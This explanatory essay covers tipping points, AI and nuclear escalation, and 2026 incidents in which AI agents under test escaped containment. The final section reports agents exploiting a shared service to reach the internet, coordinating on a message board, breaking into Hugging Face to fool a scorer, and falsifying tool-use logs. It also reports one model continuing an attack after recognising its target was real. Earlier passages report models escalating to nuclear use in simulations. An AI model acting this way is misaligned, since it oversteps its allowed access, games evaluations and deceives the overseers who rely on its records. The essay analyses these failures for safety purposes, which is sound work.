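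The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 had a similar structure. Power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. Lines touch trees fairly often, and the grid usually loses one line and keeps working. That afternoon, the alarm software at the local power company had failed, so its operators did not know how close their system was to its limits. The official inquiry blamed both poor tree trimming and the company's poor understanding of its own grid.

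An inquiry that blamed only the trees would have recommended only more trimming and left the grid just as vulnerable to the next small fault. Blaming only the trigger also leads people to judge a type of event by its usual result, even though the result depends on when the event happens. For instance, a false radar warning is more dangerous during a nuclear crisis than in a calm month.

### A model with a threshold

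A short equation shows how a slow stress can make a familiar shock dangerous:

dx/dt = h + x − x³

Here *x* is the state of the system, dx/dt is how fast that state is changing, and *h* is the slow stress. The system is at rest wherever dx/dt is zero, which happens at *x* = −1, 0 and 1 when *h* is 0. The states at −1 and 1 are stable, so the system returns to them after a small push, and 0 is the boundary between them. In the earlier picture of a ball in a valley, −1 and 1 are the floors of two valleys and 0 is the ridge. In this example, −1 represents normal conditions and 1 represents a persistent crisis.

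A shock of +0.5 moves the system from −1 to −0.5. This is short of the boundary between the two stable states, so the system returns to −1. If the stress rises to 0.3, the lower stable state moves to about −0.79 and the boundary to about −0.34. The same shock now moves the system to about −0.29, past the boundary, and it continues to the other stable state at about 1.13.

| Stress *h* | Stable state | Boundary | Shock needed to tip the system | Recovery rate |
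|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | −0.21 | 0.67 | 1.32 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | −0.52 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

As the stress rises from 0 to 0.3, the resting state moves by only 0.21, about a tenth of the original distance to the crisis state, but the shock needed to tip the system falls by more than half. Someone who watched only *x* would see conditions slightly worse than normal and miss most of the increase in risk.

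The effect on probability can be much larger. Suppose each year brings one shock, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. At *h* = 0, the chance of a shock large enough to tip the system is about 1 in 2,300 a year. At *h* = 0.3, with the same distribution of shocks, it is about 1 in 15.

Making the shocks smaller also reduces the risk. If their standard deviation were halved while the stress stayed at 0.3, the chance would fall to about 1 in 700. This qualifies the advice of Lawrence and colleagues to concentrate on stresses. Where a stress will take decades to remove, it may be better to start with the triggers, provided one measure can make many of them smaller.

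Above a stress of about 0.385, the lower stable state no longer exists, and the system moves to the crisis state without any shock. Lowering the stress to 0 does not bring it back, because the crisis state, at 1, is also stable when the stress is 0. The stress would have to fall below about −0.385 before the system returned by itself. Conditions that would have prevented a crisis may therefore not be enough to end it, which is why the definition of a threshold includes a change that is hard to reverse.

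### Stress, shock and speed

Researchers distinguish three ways a system can tip. In bifurcation-induced tipping, a slow stress removes the stable state, as happens in the model at values above 0.385. In noise-induced tipping, a shock pushes the system over the boundary while the stable state still exists. In rate-induced tipping, conditions change too quickly for the system to follow, even though it could have adapted to the same change at a slower pace.

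Tipping by speed needs a small addition to the model. Keep *h* at 0, but let the whole landscape, both valleys and the ridge, slide to the left at a speed *v*. If *y* is the system's position relative to the landscape, then

dy/dt = v + y − y³.

This is the original equation with *v* in place of *h*. At speeds below about 0.385, the system follows its valley with a lag. At higher speeds, it eventually falls behind and ends up on the wrong side of the ridge, even though the valley never becomes shallower.

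A termination shock is dangerous partly because the warming would be rapid. Within decades, the temperature would rise to near the level it would have reached without the aerosols, leaving farmers and ecosystems much less time to adapt. This is why Parker and Irvine express their limit as a rate of warming per decade.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar race between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them. They point out that a widening gap does not by itself show that control has become inadequate, and that neither quantity has an agreed unit. The comparison is therefore a reason to watch the pace of change, but nobody can yet say what pace would be too fast.

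The right remedy depends on which kind of tipping is likely. Reducing emissions lowers a stress, spare aircraft protect against a shock, and a gradual phase-out limits the rate of change. Spare aircraft would not help if a programme's owners chose to end it abruptly.

### Slower recovery as a warning

The last column of the table gives the rate at which the system recovers from a small push. At *h* = 0, the displacement halves in 0.35 units of time. Halving takes 0.81 units at *h* = 0.3 and about 3.7 at *h* = 0.38. The recovery rate approaches zero as the system nears the threshold, which researchers call critical slowing down. A system that recovers more and more slowly may therefore be close to tipping.

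Small random disturbances constantly push the system, so analysts do not need to push it themselves. When the system recovers slowly, each measurement resembles the previous one more closely. In the model, the correlation between measurements one unit of time apart rises from 0.14 at *h* = 0 to 0.42 at *h* = 0.3, and the variance, a measure of how widely the state fluctuates, becomes 2.3 times as large.

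The best evidence for these signals comes from experiments on whole lakes. In a study published in 2011, Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to an American lake over three years while monitoring a similar lake nearby. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. In a study published in 2017, Pace and colleagues fertilised two lakes to cause an algal bloom and stopped fertilising one when the signals crossed limits chosen in advance. The bloom in that lake soon faded, while the other lake had a large one.

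The evidence for warning signals is much weaker outside experiments. Dakos and co-authors found that recovery from disturbances slowed before eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past. But Ditlevsen and Johnsen found no such warning before the sudden warmings of the last ice age and concluded that random shocks had probably caused them. In a study of major stock market crashes, Guttal and co-authors found that prices became more variable beforehand but did not recover more slowly. In 2023, O'Brien and co-authors tested many signals on plankton records from lakes around the world, and most did no better than chance.

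Missed warnings are to be expected whenever a shock tips a system that is still far from the point where its stable state disappears. They are also likely when stress rises too fast for the data to show a trend. In the model, with measurements one unit of time apart, distinguishing a correlation of 0.14 from one of 0.42 with reasonable confidence takes about 100 measurements before the stress rises and 100 after. With 20 on each side, the difference would be no larger than the usual random error. A society that takes one measurement a year would need two centuries to collect 100 on each side.

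False alarms have several causes. Fluctuations also grow when shocks become larger, whether or not a threshold is near. Boettiger and Hastings showed in 2012 that researchers who study only systems known to have collapsed will find apparent warnings even where chance caused the collapse. A larger share of alarms is false when few systems are approaching a threshold. If 2 of 100 systems are approaching one, a test that detects 80% of those but also raises an alarm for 10% of the others will raise about 11 alarms, of which fewer than 2 are correct.

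Even a genuine signal may be of little use for predicting when a system will collapse. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea temperatures to estimate that a major system of Atlantic currents would collapse around the middle of this century, most likely between 2025 and 2095. A year later, Ben-Yami and co-authors showed that uncertainties in the data and the method widened the range to 2050–8065. Slower recovery is a good reason to investigate a system and sometimes justifies a cheap precaution, but rarely an expensive one.

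### Where the model fails for societies

The equation has one state variable, one stress and fixed rules. Nobody has measured *x* or *h* for a country, and a society in crisis can move to conditions that nobody foresaw. An abrupt change does not prove that there is a threshold, because a very large shock can do very large damage even in a system with only one stable state.

People also look ahead, whereas the system in the model responds only to its present state. Forecasts would create the strong incentive to restart an aerosol programme long before the temperature had risen much. Learning can also change the rules. After the 2003 blackout, the United States replaced voluntary reliability standards for its power grid with compulsory ones. In the model's terms, this deepened the valley, which in the equation can happen only through a change in *h*.

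Learning from experience does not always make a society safer. In a town behind an embankment, each year without a flood seems to confirm that the low ground is a good place to build. Trial and error works when early mistakes are small enough to survive and clear enough to interpret, but near a threshold, the first clear sign of a mistake may be the crisis.

Warnings are hard to assess because they change what people do. If a regulator announced that a bank was close to failure, depositors might withdraw their money and cause the failure. If the bank instead raised more capital and survived, the warning would later look like a false alarm. Pace and co-authors could show that their warning had been correct because a second lake had continued to receive fertiliser, but there is no equivalent comparison for a country.

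These objections rule out using the equation to predict when a society will tip, but it still illustrates how a system can lose much of its ability to absorb shocks while its ordinary condition barely changes. An analyst can look for that loss directly by counting the spare beds, aircraft or trained staff that remain.

### Latent capability in an AI model

AI models can also have latent capabilities. What a model can do depends partly on the instructions people give it and on the software around it, which gives it tools and stores its notes. A change in either can let the model use an ability it already had.

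In 2022, Kojima and colleagues gave one of OpenAI's language models a set of arithmetic word problems, and it solved 17.7%. When they added "Let's think step by step" after each question, the same model solved 78.7% without any retraining. A fair comparison between different models requires the same method for all of them.

The higher figure matters more for judging risk because an attacker can use the best method available. Testing the model only without the extra words would have underestimated what it could do. Developers and users can also improve instructions and software after a model's release without retraining it, so a pre-release safety test may no longer describe what the model can do.

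The two scores in this comparison cannot reveal a threshold, and the same words may help less with other tasks or with newer models, many of which already work through problems in steps. Solving arithmetic problems is also not a hazard in itself. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the harm an autonomous AI system could do depends on its capability together with its freedom to act, its access to outside systems and its ability to keep operating. A capable model without that access may therefore pose a latent risk that becomes active when somebody connects it. A company that runs its own model can refuse some of those connections, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can decide what to connect it to.

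## AI and the risk of nuclear escalation

Several trends are now changing the conditions around nuclear war at the same time, which makes it a converging risk. Militaries are adopting AI, China is expanding its arsenal, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces has ended. Attackers also have better tools for breaking into networks and faking images. These trends could make it harder, in a crisis, to tell a false alarm from a real attack, which would be dangerous even if they didn't make any leader want war.

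### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The data came from new Soviet satellites that monitored American missile fields. Relations between the two countries were very bad, partly because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

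Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He knew that the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar, which can detect missiles only later in their flight, had picked up nothing. He was still unsure, and years afterwards he put the odds that the alarm was real at about fifty-fifty.

Specialists disagree about how close the incident came to causing war. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and in 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither Russia nor the United States could decide to use nuclear weapons on data from a single system. But Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command and a former American missile launch officer, called the incident the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war.

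Some of the conditions that helped Petrov still hold. The United States and Russia both have satellites and radar, so they can check a warning from one against the other. The protection is weaker elsewhere. China's warning system is newer, and a missile could fly between India and Pakistan in well under ten minutes, which leaves little time to confirm a warning.

Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve more than a few missiles. That argument would be less convincing today, because military planners openly discuss strikes with only a few nuclear weapons. His distrust of the computer may be even harder to reproduce. If AI makes warning systems more accurate, there will be fewer false alarms, but operators who have seen a system be right for years will have little practice in doubting it.

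### From a signal to a launch order

Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Satellites can detect their engines within a minute or two, but radar may need another ten minutes or more to confirm the attack, and carrying out a launch order also takes time. A leader who wanted to respond before the missiles landed might have ten minutes or less to decide.

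The process starts with detection. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. More automation could save time at this stage, but it could also remove the person who knows why a sensor might be wrong.

The next step is confirmation by a different kind of sensor. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, which it describes as AI-enabled, could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. These missiles fly lower than ballistic missiles for much of their route, so ground radar detects them later. Satellites can still detect the rockets that launch them, so the missiles delay confirmation more than they delay the first warning. During the Cold War, submarines near an enemy's coast could already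 strike within about ten minutes.

Leaders then interpret the warning in light of what else they believe about the crisis. AI-generated images and videos can persuade a leader that an attack is likely before any warning arrives, even though they cannot make a missile appear on radar. According to AI Frontiers, American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online.

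An example with invented numbers shows how much these beliefs matter. Suppose satellites give a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and detect 99% of real attacks. Suppose radar is equally reliable and its errors are independent of the satellites'. The table shows how likely an attack is after a satellite alarm, and how likely it still is if radar then detects nothing.

| Situation | Chance of attack that day before any alarm | After a satellite alarm | If radar then sees nothing |
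|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Tense | 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 0.1% |
| Severe crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1% |

The same alarm is therefore far more worrying in a severe crisis. If a faked video convinced a leader that a tense day was a severe crisis, the leader's estimate of the chance of an attack after a satellite alarm would be 50% instead of 9%. Waiting for the radar would lower that estimate to 1%, so losing the time to wait would be more dangerous than the video.

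Intelligence staff and military advisers shape a leader's decision about using nuclear weapons by telling the leader what the enemy intends and which responses are available. AI could affect this advice even if it never had any authority over weapons. For example, if an AI-generated summary left out the reasons to doubt a warning of attack, the leader could decide without that information, even with everyone in the chain of command still in place.

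Leaders need working communications to consult each other, reach the enemy and give orders. A cyberattack could cut these links or put false data into them. Even an intrusion meant only for spying could look like preparation for an attack. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, warned in August 2026 that AI could enhance cyberattacks and speed up targeting in ways that leave less time for decisions, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*. AI models have become much better at attacking simulated company networks, but nuclear command networks are more isolated, and no AI-assisted attack is publicly known to have broken into one.

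### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump did not accept. Negotiators reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement, but a Kremlin spokesman said any extension would have to be formal.

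No replacement followed in the next nine months. In late September the Kremlin said that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). President Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

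The main obstacle to a new treaty is disagreement about who should take part. The United States wants to include China, whose arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to over 600. China refuses because its arsenal is still much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Russia wants to include Britain and France. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) cites estimates that China may have about 1,000 warheads by 2030, and that the United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000, about 1,700 of them deployed. The estimate of 1,700 does not mean that either country broke the earlier treaty, which counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.

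New START's expiry changed less than the headlines suggested, because the United States and Russia had already lost much of the useful information the treaty provided. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and Russia stopped sharing required data in 2023. Satellite images show missile silos and bombers, but not how many warheads a missile carries. Without inspections, each country has more reason to assume the worst about the other.

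Larger arsenals would make a war caused by a false alarm more destructive, although they do not by themselves make false alarms more likely. The growth of China's arsenal also complicates planning, because three large nuclear powers form three pairs of rivals instead of one, and a warhead built to deter one rival also threatens the other.

The United States and Russia did take one useful step on the day the treaty expired by agreeing to restore the high-level military dialogue that had stopped in 2021. During a false alarm, a telephone call may be more useful than an inspection because it can provide new information within minutes, though calls cannot replace inspections.

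### Language models in simulated crises

Nuclear-armed states have never fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so researchers have tested AI models in simulated crises. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues gave five language models control of invented countries during a 14-day crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to attack. All the models were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear weapons, and none de-escalated over the course of a game.

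*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national security experts and language models responded to the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The simulation did not include nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played 14 times, counting its game against itself as two.

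| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for use on or near a battlefield, while strategic ones threaten an enemy's homeland. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

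The results also depended heavily on the rules. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not explain the whole change. The simulation also had random accidents that could replace a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, although it had already chosen very aggressive moves, while Gemini's one all-out war was deliberate. The title of a critique, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, is a parody of the headline that these three cases would support.

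*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, used single questions instead of games. It asked eight models for advice on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. No model chose nuclear use in as many as 2% of its answers about escalation, and one never chose it. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

The two studies' results are closer than these percentages make them look. Payne counted nuclear use per game, and the two players together made an average of about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. Payne's models also faced an opponent who could retaliate, which would raise that share.

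For a government that wants advice, the models' inconsistency may matter more than the average rate. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question about escalation five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. The researchers used a setting that allows random variation, so another setting might give steadier answers, though not necessarily better ones. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

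It is unclear why the models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the texts models learn from contain much more about making threats than about accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because they want to deter enemies, and they keep many of their doubts private.

The escalation may instead come from the game itself. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a few games run at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The models avoided war when they could set their own goals, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson say they ran too few games to settle the question.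 They also let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a list.

The most important objection, made by Panda and Reddie, is that these games provide data about language models, not about how people behave in a nuclear crisis. A real headquarters would also be more likely to ask a model to summarise intelligence or compare options than to choose between war and surrender. None of these nuclear simulations measured whether a model's advice changed a human leader's decision. They are good evidence that nobody should trust such advice without testing it, but they do not show how likely a war is.

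### How AI could reduce the danger

AI could also make nuclear war less likely. Agahi suggests it could improve how early-warning systems process, verify and present information. A system that recognised reflected sunlight would not have raised the Soviet false alarm of 1983. If AI cut the time needed to compare sensor data from five minutes to one, leaders would gain four minutes to think. AI could also help inspectors search satellite images for new missile silos.

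AI can give governments better sensing and more time to decide, but the effect on nuclear risk depends on how they use them. A general could use a few extra minutes for another check, or treat them as a reason to demand a faster decision. If AI helps one country find another's mobile missile launchers, the second country may fear losing them in a surprise attack and decide to fire sooner. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the United States is adding AI to systems for predicting missile launches and stopping them in advance. How much this work affects nuclear planning is not publicly known.

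Governments have strong reasons to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. AI Frontiers points out that political leaders are unlikely to give away the most important decision they could make, and that a model would have no past nuclear war to learn from. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military found none about nuclear decisions, although published requests may leave out the most secret work.

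Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China said so jointly in November 2024. These declarations rule out an AI system with authority to launch, which is the least likely danger. They barely address AI that shapes the advice leaders receive, and a leader with two minutes to decide and only one computer assessment to go on would still formally be in control.

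A government might delegate the decision to launch nuclear weapons if it feared that a surprise attack would kill its leaders first. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s because of this fear. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership failed, Perimeter could pass launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. People remained part of the system, but the same fear could make automation attractive again.

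The Federation of American Scientists recommends stricter approval for AI in systems connected to nuclear weapons, along with independent review, records of what each system did, and tests of how people work with it. These measures would make the promise of human control more concrete, but other countries would find them hard to verify.

### Documented changes and the most dangerous next step

The best-documented uses of AI are outside nuclear decisions, but public information about nuclear command is limited, so this is only weak reassurance. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, say in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that putting AI into American nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to other uses. That may change, because the United States is replacing much of its nuclear force and its command system at the same time. Defense Daily's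 *STRATCOM* reports that Admiral Correll listed AI integration as part of the modernisation effort.

| Trend | Documented | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| AI in warning | Partly automated systems detect and track possible launches | AI decides whether an attack is real |
| AI in intelligence and planning | The United States used it in the war with Iran | AI advice changes a nuclear decision |
| Weaker arms control | No binding limits on the two largest arsenals since February 2026 | A rapid build-up far above the old limits |
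| Cyber threats | The United States is working on AI to protect nuclear command networks | An AI-assisted attack disrupts nuclear command |
| Synthetic media | Leaders of nuclear-armed states have reacted to AI-generated images | A fake contributes to a nuclear alert |

Losing independent confirmation before a leader decides would raise the danger more than any other single change. This could happen if leaders felt they had to act before radar could check a satellite warning, or if one AI system interpreted the data from both and made the same mistake with each. In the severe crisis in the earlier example, two independent alarms would raise the probability of an attack to 99.9%. If the radar alarm repeated the satellites' error, the probability would still be about 50%, but a leader who believed the alarms were independent would feel almost certain. This could happen even if every government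 kept its promise of human control.

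## Safeguards that fail together: AI agent incidents in 2026

Common-cause failure occurs when several safeguards fail at once because they share a weakness, as when two alarms repeat the same error. In 2026 this problem appeared in tests of AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to work through a task without step-by-step human direction. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into the systems of real organisations during tests that should have stayed inside closed environments.

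### How much a shared cause matters

Suppose a company relies on two safeguards that each fail in 1% of tests. If their failures are independent, both fail in 0.01% of tests.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats both. That cause is present in 0.1% of tests. Each safeguard also fails for separate reasons in about 0.9% of tests, and those failures coincide in 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%, of tests. Both safeguards therefore fail together in about 0.11% of tests, about eleven times as often as if their failures were independent.

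A third safeguard of the same quality would make total failure a hundred times rarer if all three were independent. If the shared cause also makes the third one fail, the rate falls only from 0.108% to 0.100%. Making the shared cause half as common would help far more, cutting the rate to 0.058% with only the original two safeguards.

Engineers call the tenth in this example the beta factor. Nuclear engineers estimate it from decades of equipment records, but AI test environments have no comparable history. The 2026 incidents can therefore show which safeguards shared a weakness, but not how often safeguards will fail together.

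### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without the filters and instructions that restrain its released products. Safety therefore depended mainly on containment.

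The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. Both barriers depended on a single internal service that supplied the agents with software packages. Agents exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet and also used it to exchange messages.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the scale of the attack. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They gained administrator-level control of one group of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories.

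The agents were trying to pass the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They had found a way to generate the answers within hours, but in their reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched that check on, so the agents could have cheated without the attack.

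### Warnings between May and July

OpenAI had several chances to stop the activity before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents in the shared service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service; around this time an internal team sees both the messages and the forbidden access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test, and they advise that it need not stop |
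| 4–5 July | Agent activity makes the service crash, and staff discover that agents have taken administrator-level control of it |
| 7 July | Tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and connect its agents with the break-in |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed some of these signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI doesn't explain why staff let the test continue on 27 June. One likely reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack, so an alert that would be alarming elsewhere seems normal.

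In early July, OpenAI fixed the flaws that staff had found, which closed one way through the barriers. But it kept the service, so both barriers still depended on the same software. Agents were back on the internet less than two days after a rebuilt version of the service came online.

The earlier failures had also affected the model behind most of the attack, an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It was being trained while agents could use the first message board and the internet connection. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for using tools it was not supposed to use, and that it did this more often as training went on. Besides sharing a weakness, the safeguards therefore probably failed in a cascade, with weak containment in the spring making the model less restrained by July.

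The test itself was also a common cause of these failures. Because it was meant to measure a model's full hacking ability, it left out the usual filters, gave agents a reason to break into systems, and made alerts harder to interpret. An analyst who counted filters, model training, isolation and monitoring as four independent layers would have greatly overestimated the protection they provided.

Records of what the agents did are another safeguard, and the two reports are hard to reconcile on how reliable those records are. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found clear signs of falsified tool use in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied. The falsifications METR saw were small tests aimed at the scorer, not at human investigators, though METR could not rule out having missed more sophisticated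 ones.

METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI and could not question the main model. It analysed most of the transcripts with AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and warned that these models were often unreliable. METR independently checked the evidence about what the agents did, but its agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well the safeguards worked or the planned repairs. The explanation of why the safeguards failed therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

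### One contractor and several companies

OpenAI's public statement on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in 6 of 141,006 test runs, Claude models gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations. In one case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

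These models did not need to break out of their test environments, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that provided the environments, had left an internet connection open. Neither company had noticed, and the models' instructions said that they had no internet access. The mistake defeated two safeguards at once, because it opened the network and gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

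The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility early but concluded that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic sees a possible improvement but cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

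Spot checks would probably have missed these intrusions. Someone who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions either. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed outside systems in January. Nobody discovered it until August.

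Meta's case came to light in early August. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another firm and changed its internal systems. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular. Irregular also ran the environment in an incident that OpenAI reported on 4 August. ComplexDiscovery distinguishes that incident from the break-in at Hugging Face.

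Irregular, the contractor, gives its own account in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It invented a company name for one scenario without realising that it matched a real website. Because the environment was connected to the internet, several customers' models attacked the real site in a small fraction of runs. Irregular says that the later disclosures concern this same issue and are not materially separate incidents. But Anthropic's three incidents occurred in three different scenarios, so the matching name can explain only one of them, while the open internet connection was common to all three.

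The three companies' announcements therefore describe something closer to one failure than to three independent ones. Counting them separately would overstate how often contractors make such mistakes. They are better evidence of how much the companies depend on the same suppliers. AI developers hire outside testers partly for an independent view, and Irregular's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A flaw in one tester's methods can affect what several developers believe about their models at the same time.

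### The trends that met

This is a converging risk in the sense used here because four trends affected the same safeguard, the containment of models under test. The evidence is stronger for some trends than for others.

An agent that works autonomously for longer has more time to look for another route when a task is blocked. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. Developers have a good reason to train agents to persist, because persistence helps with long legitimate tasks, but a persistent agent given an impossible task can end up searching for ways to cheat.

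The number of agents matters because agents can share what they find. Suppose 1,000 isolated agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding a way out. On average, one gets out. If the agents can communicate, and the first to succeed tells the others and they all follow, there is a 63% chance that all 1,000 get out, so the average rises to 632. Real agents may not all follow, but most did in July. Of the 533 agents METR looked at, all of which were active on the message board before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, even though agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

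Network access is hard to remove because agents need it to get the software they work with. Irregular adds that some tests need a controlled internet connection to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet. A fully disconnected test is safer but may underestimate what a model could do for a criminal.

Pressure to test quickly is the least certain of the four. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release, and OpenAI restarted its tests two days after taking a compromised service offline. Such schedules leave little time to check every connection. But Irregular attributes its mistake to human error and unclear communication about the test setup, and neither company says haste was the cause.

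### Interacting agents and shared models

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) described some of these dangers in advance, using a hypothetical electricity grid in which AI agents trade power. It considered whether the agents might all buy or sell at once, keep prices high without an explicit agreement, or develop forms of communication that nobody had designed. In the July incident, agents did communicate in a way nobody had planned, though they had already learned in training to collaborate through an official tool.

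A group of agents may also do things that no member could do alone. METR saw some agents risk failing their own tasks to run experiments for the rest. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the message board. Judging a group from tests of single agents is therefore risky. METR was less sure how much the cooperation had achieved, because the agents sometimes got in each other's way and, by 13 July, had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

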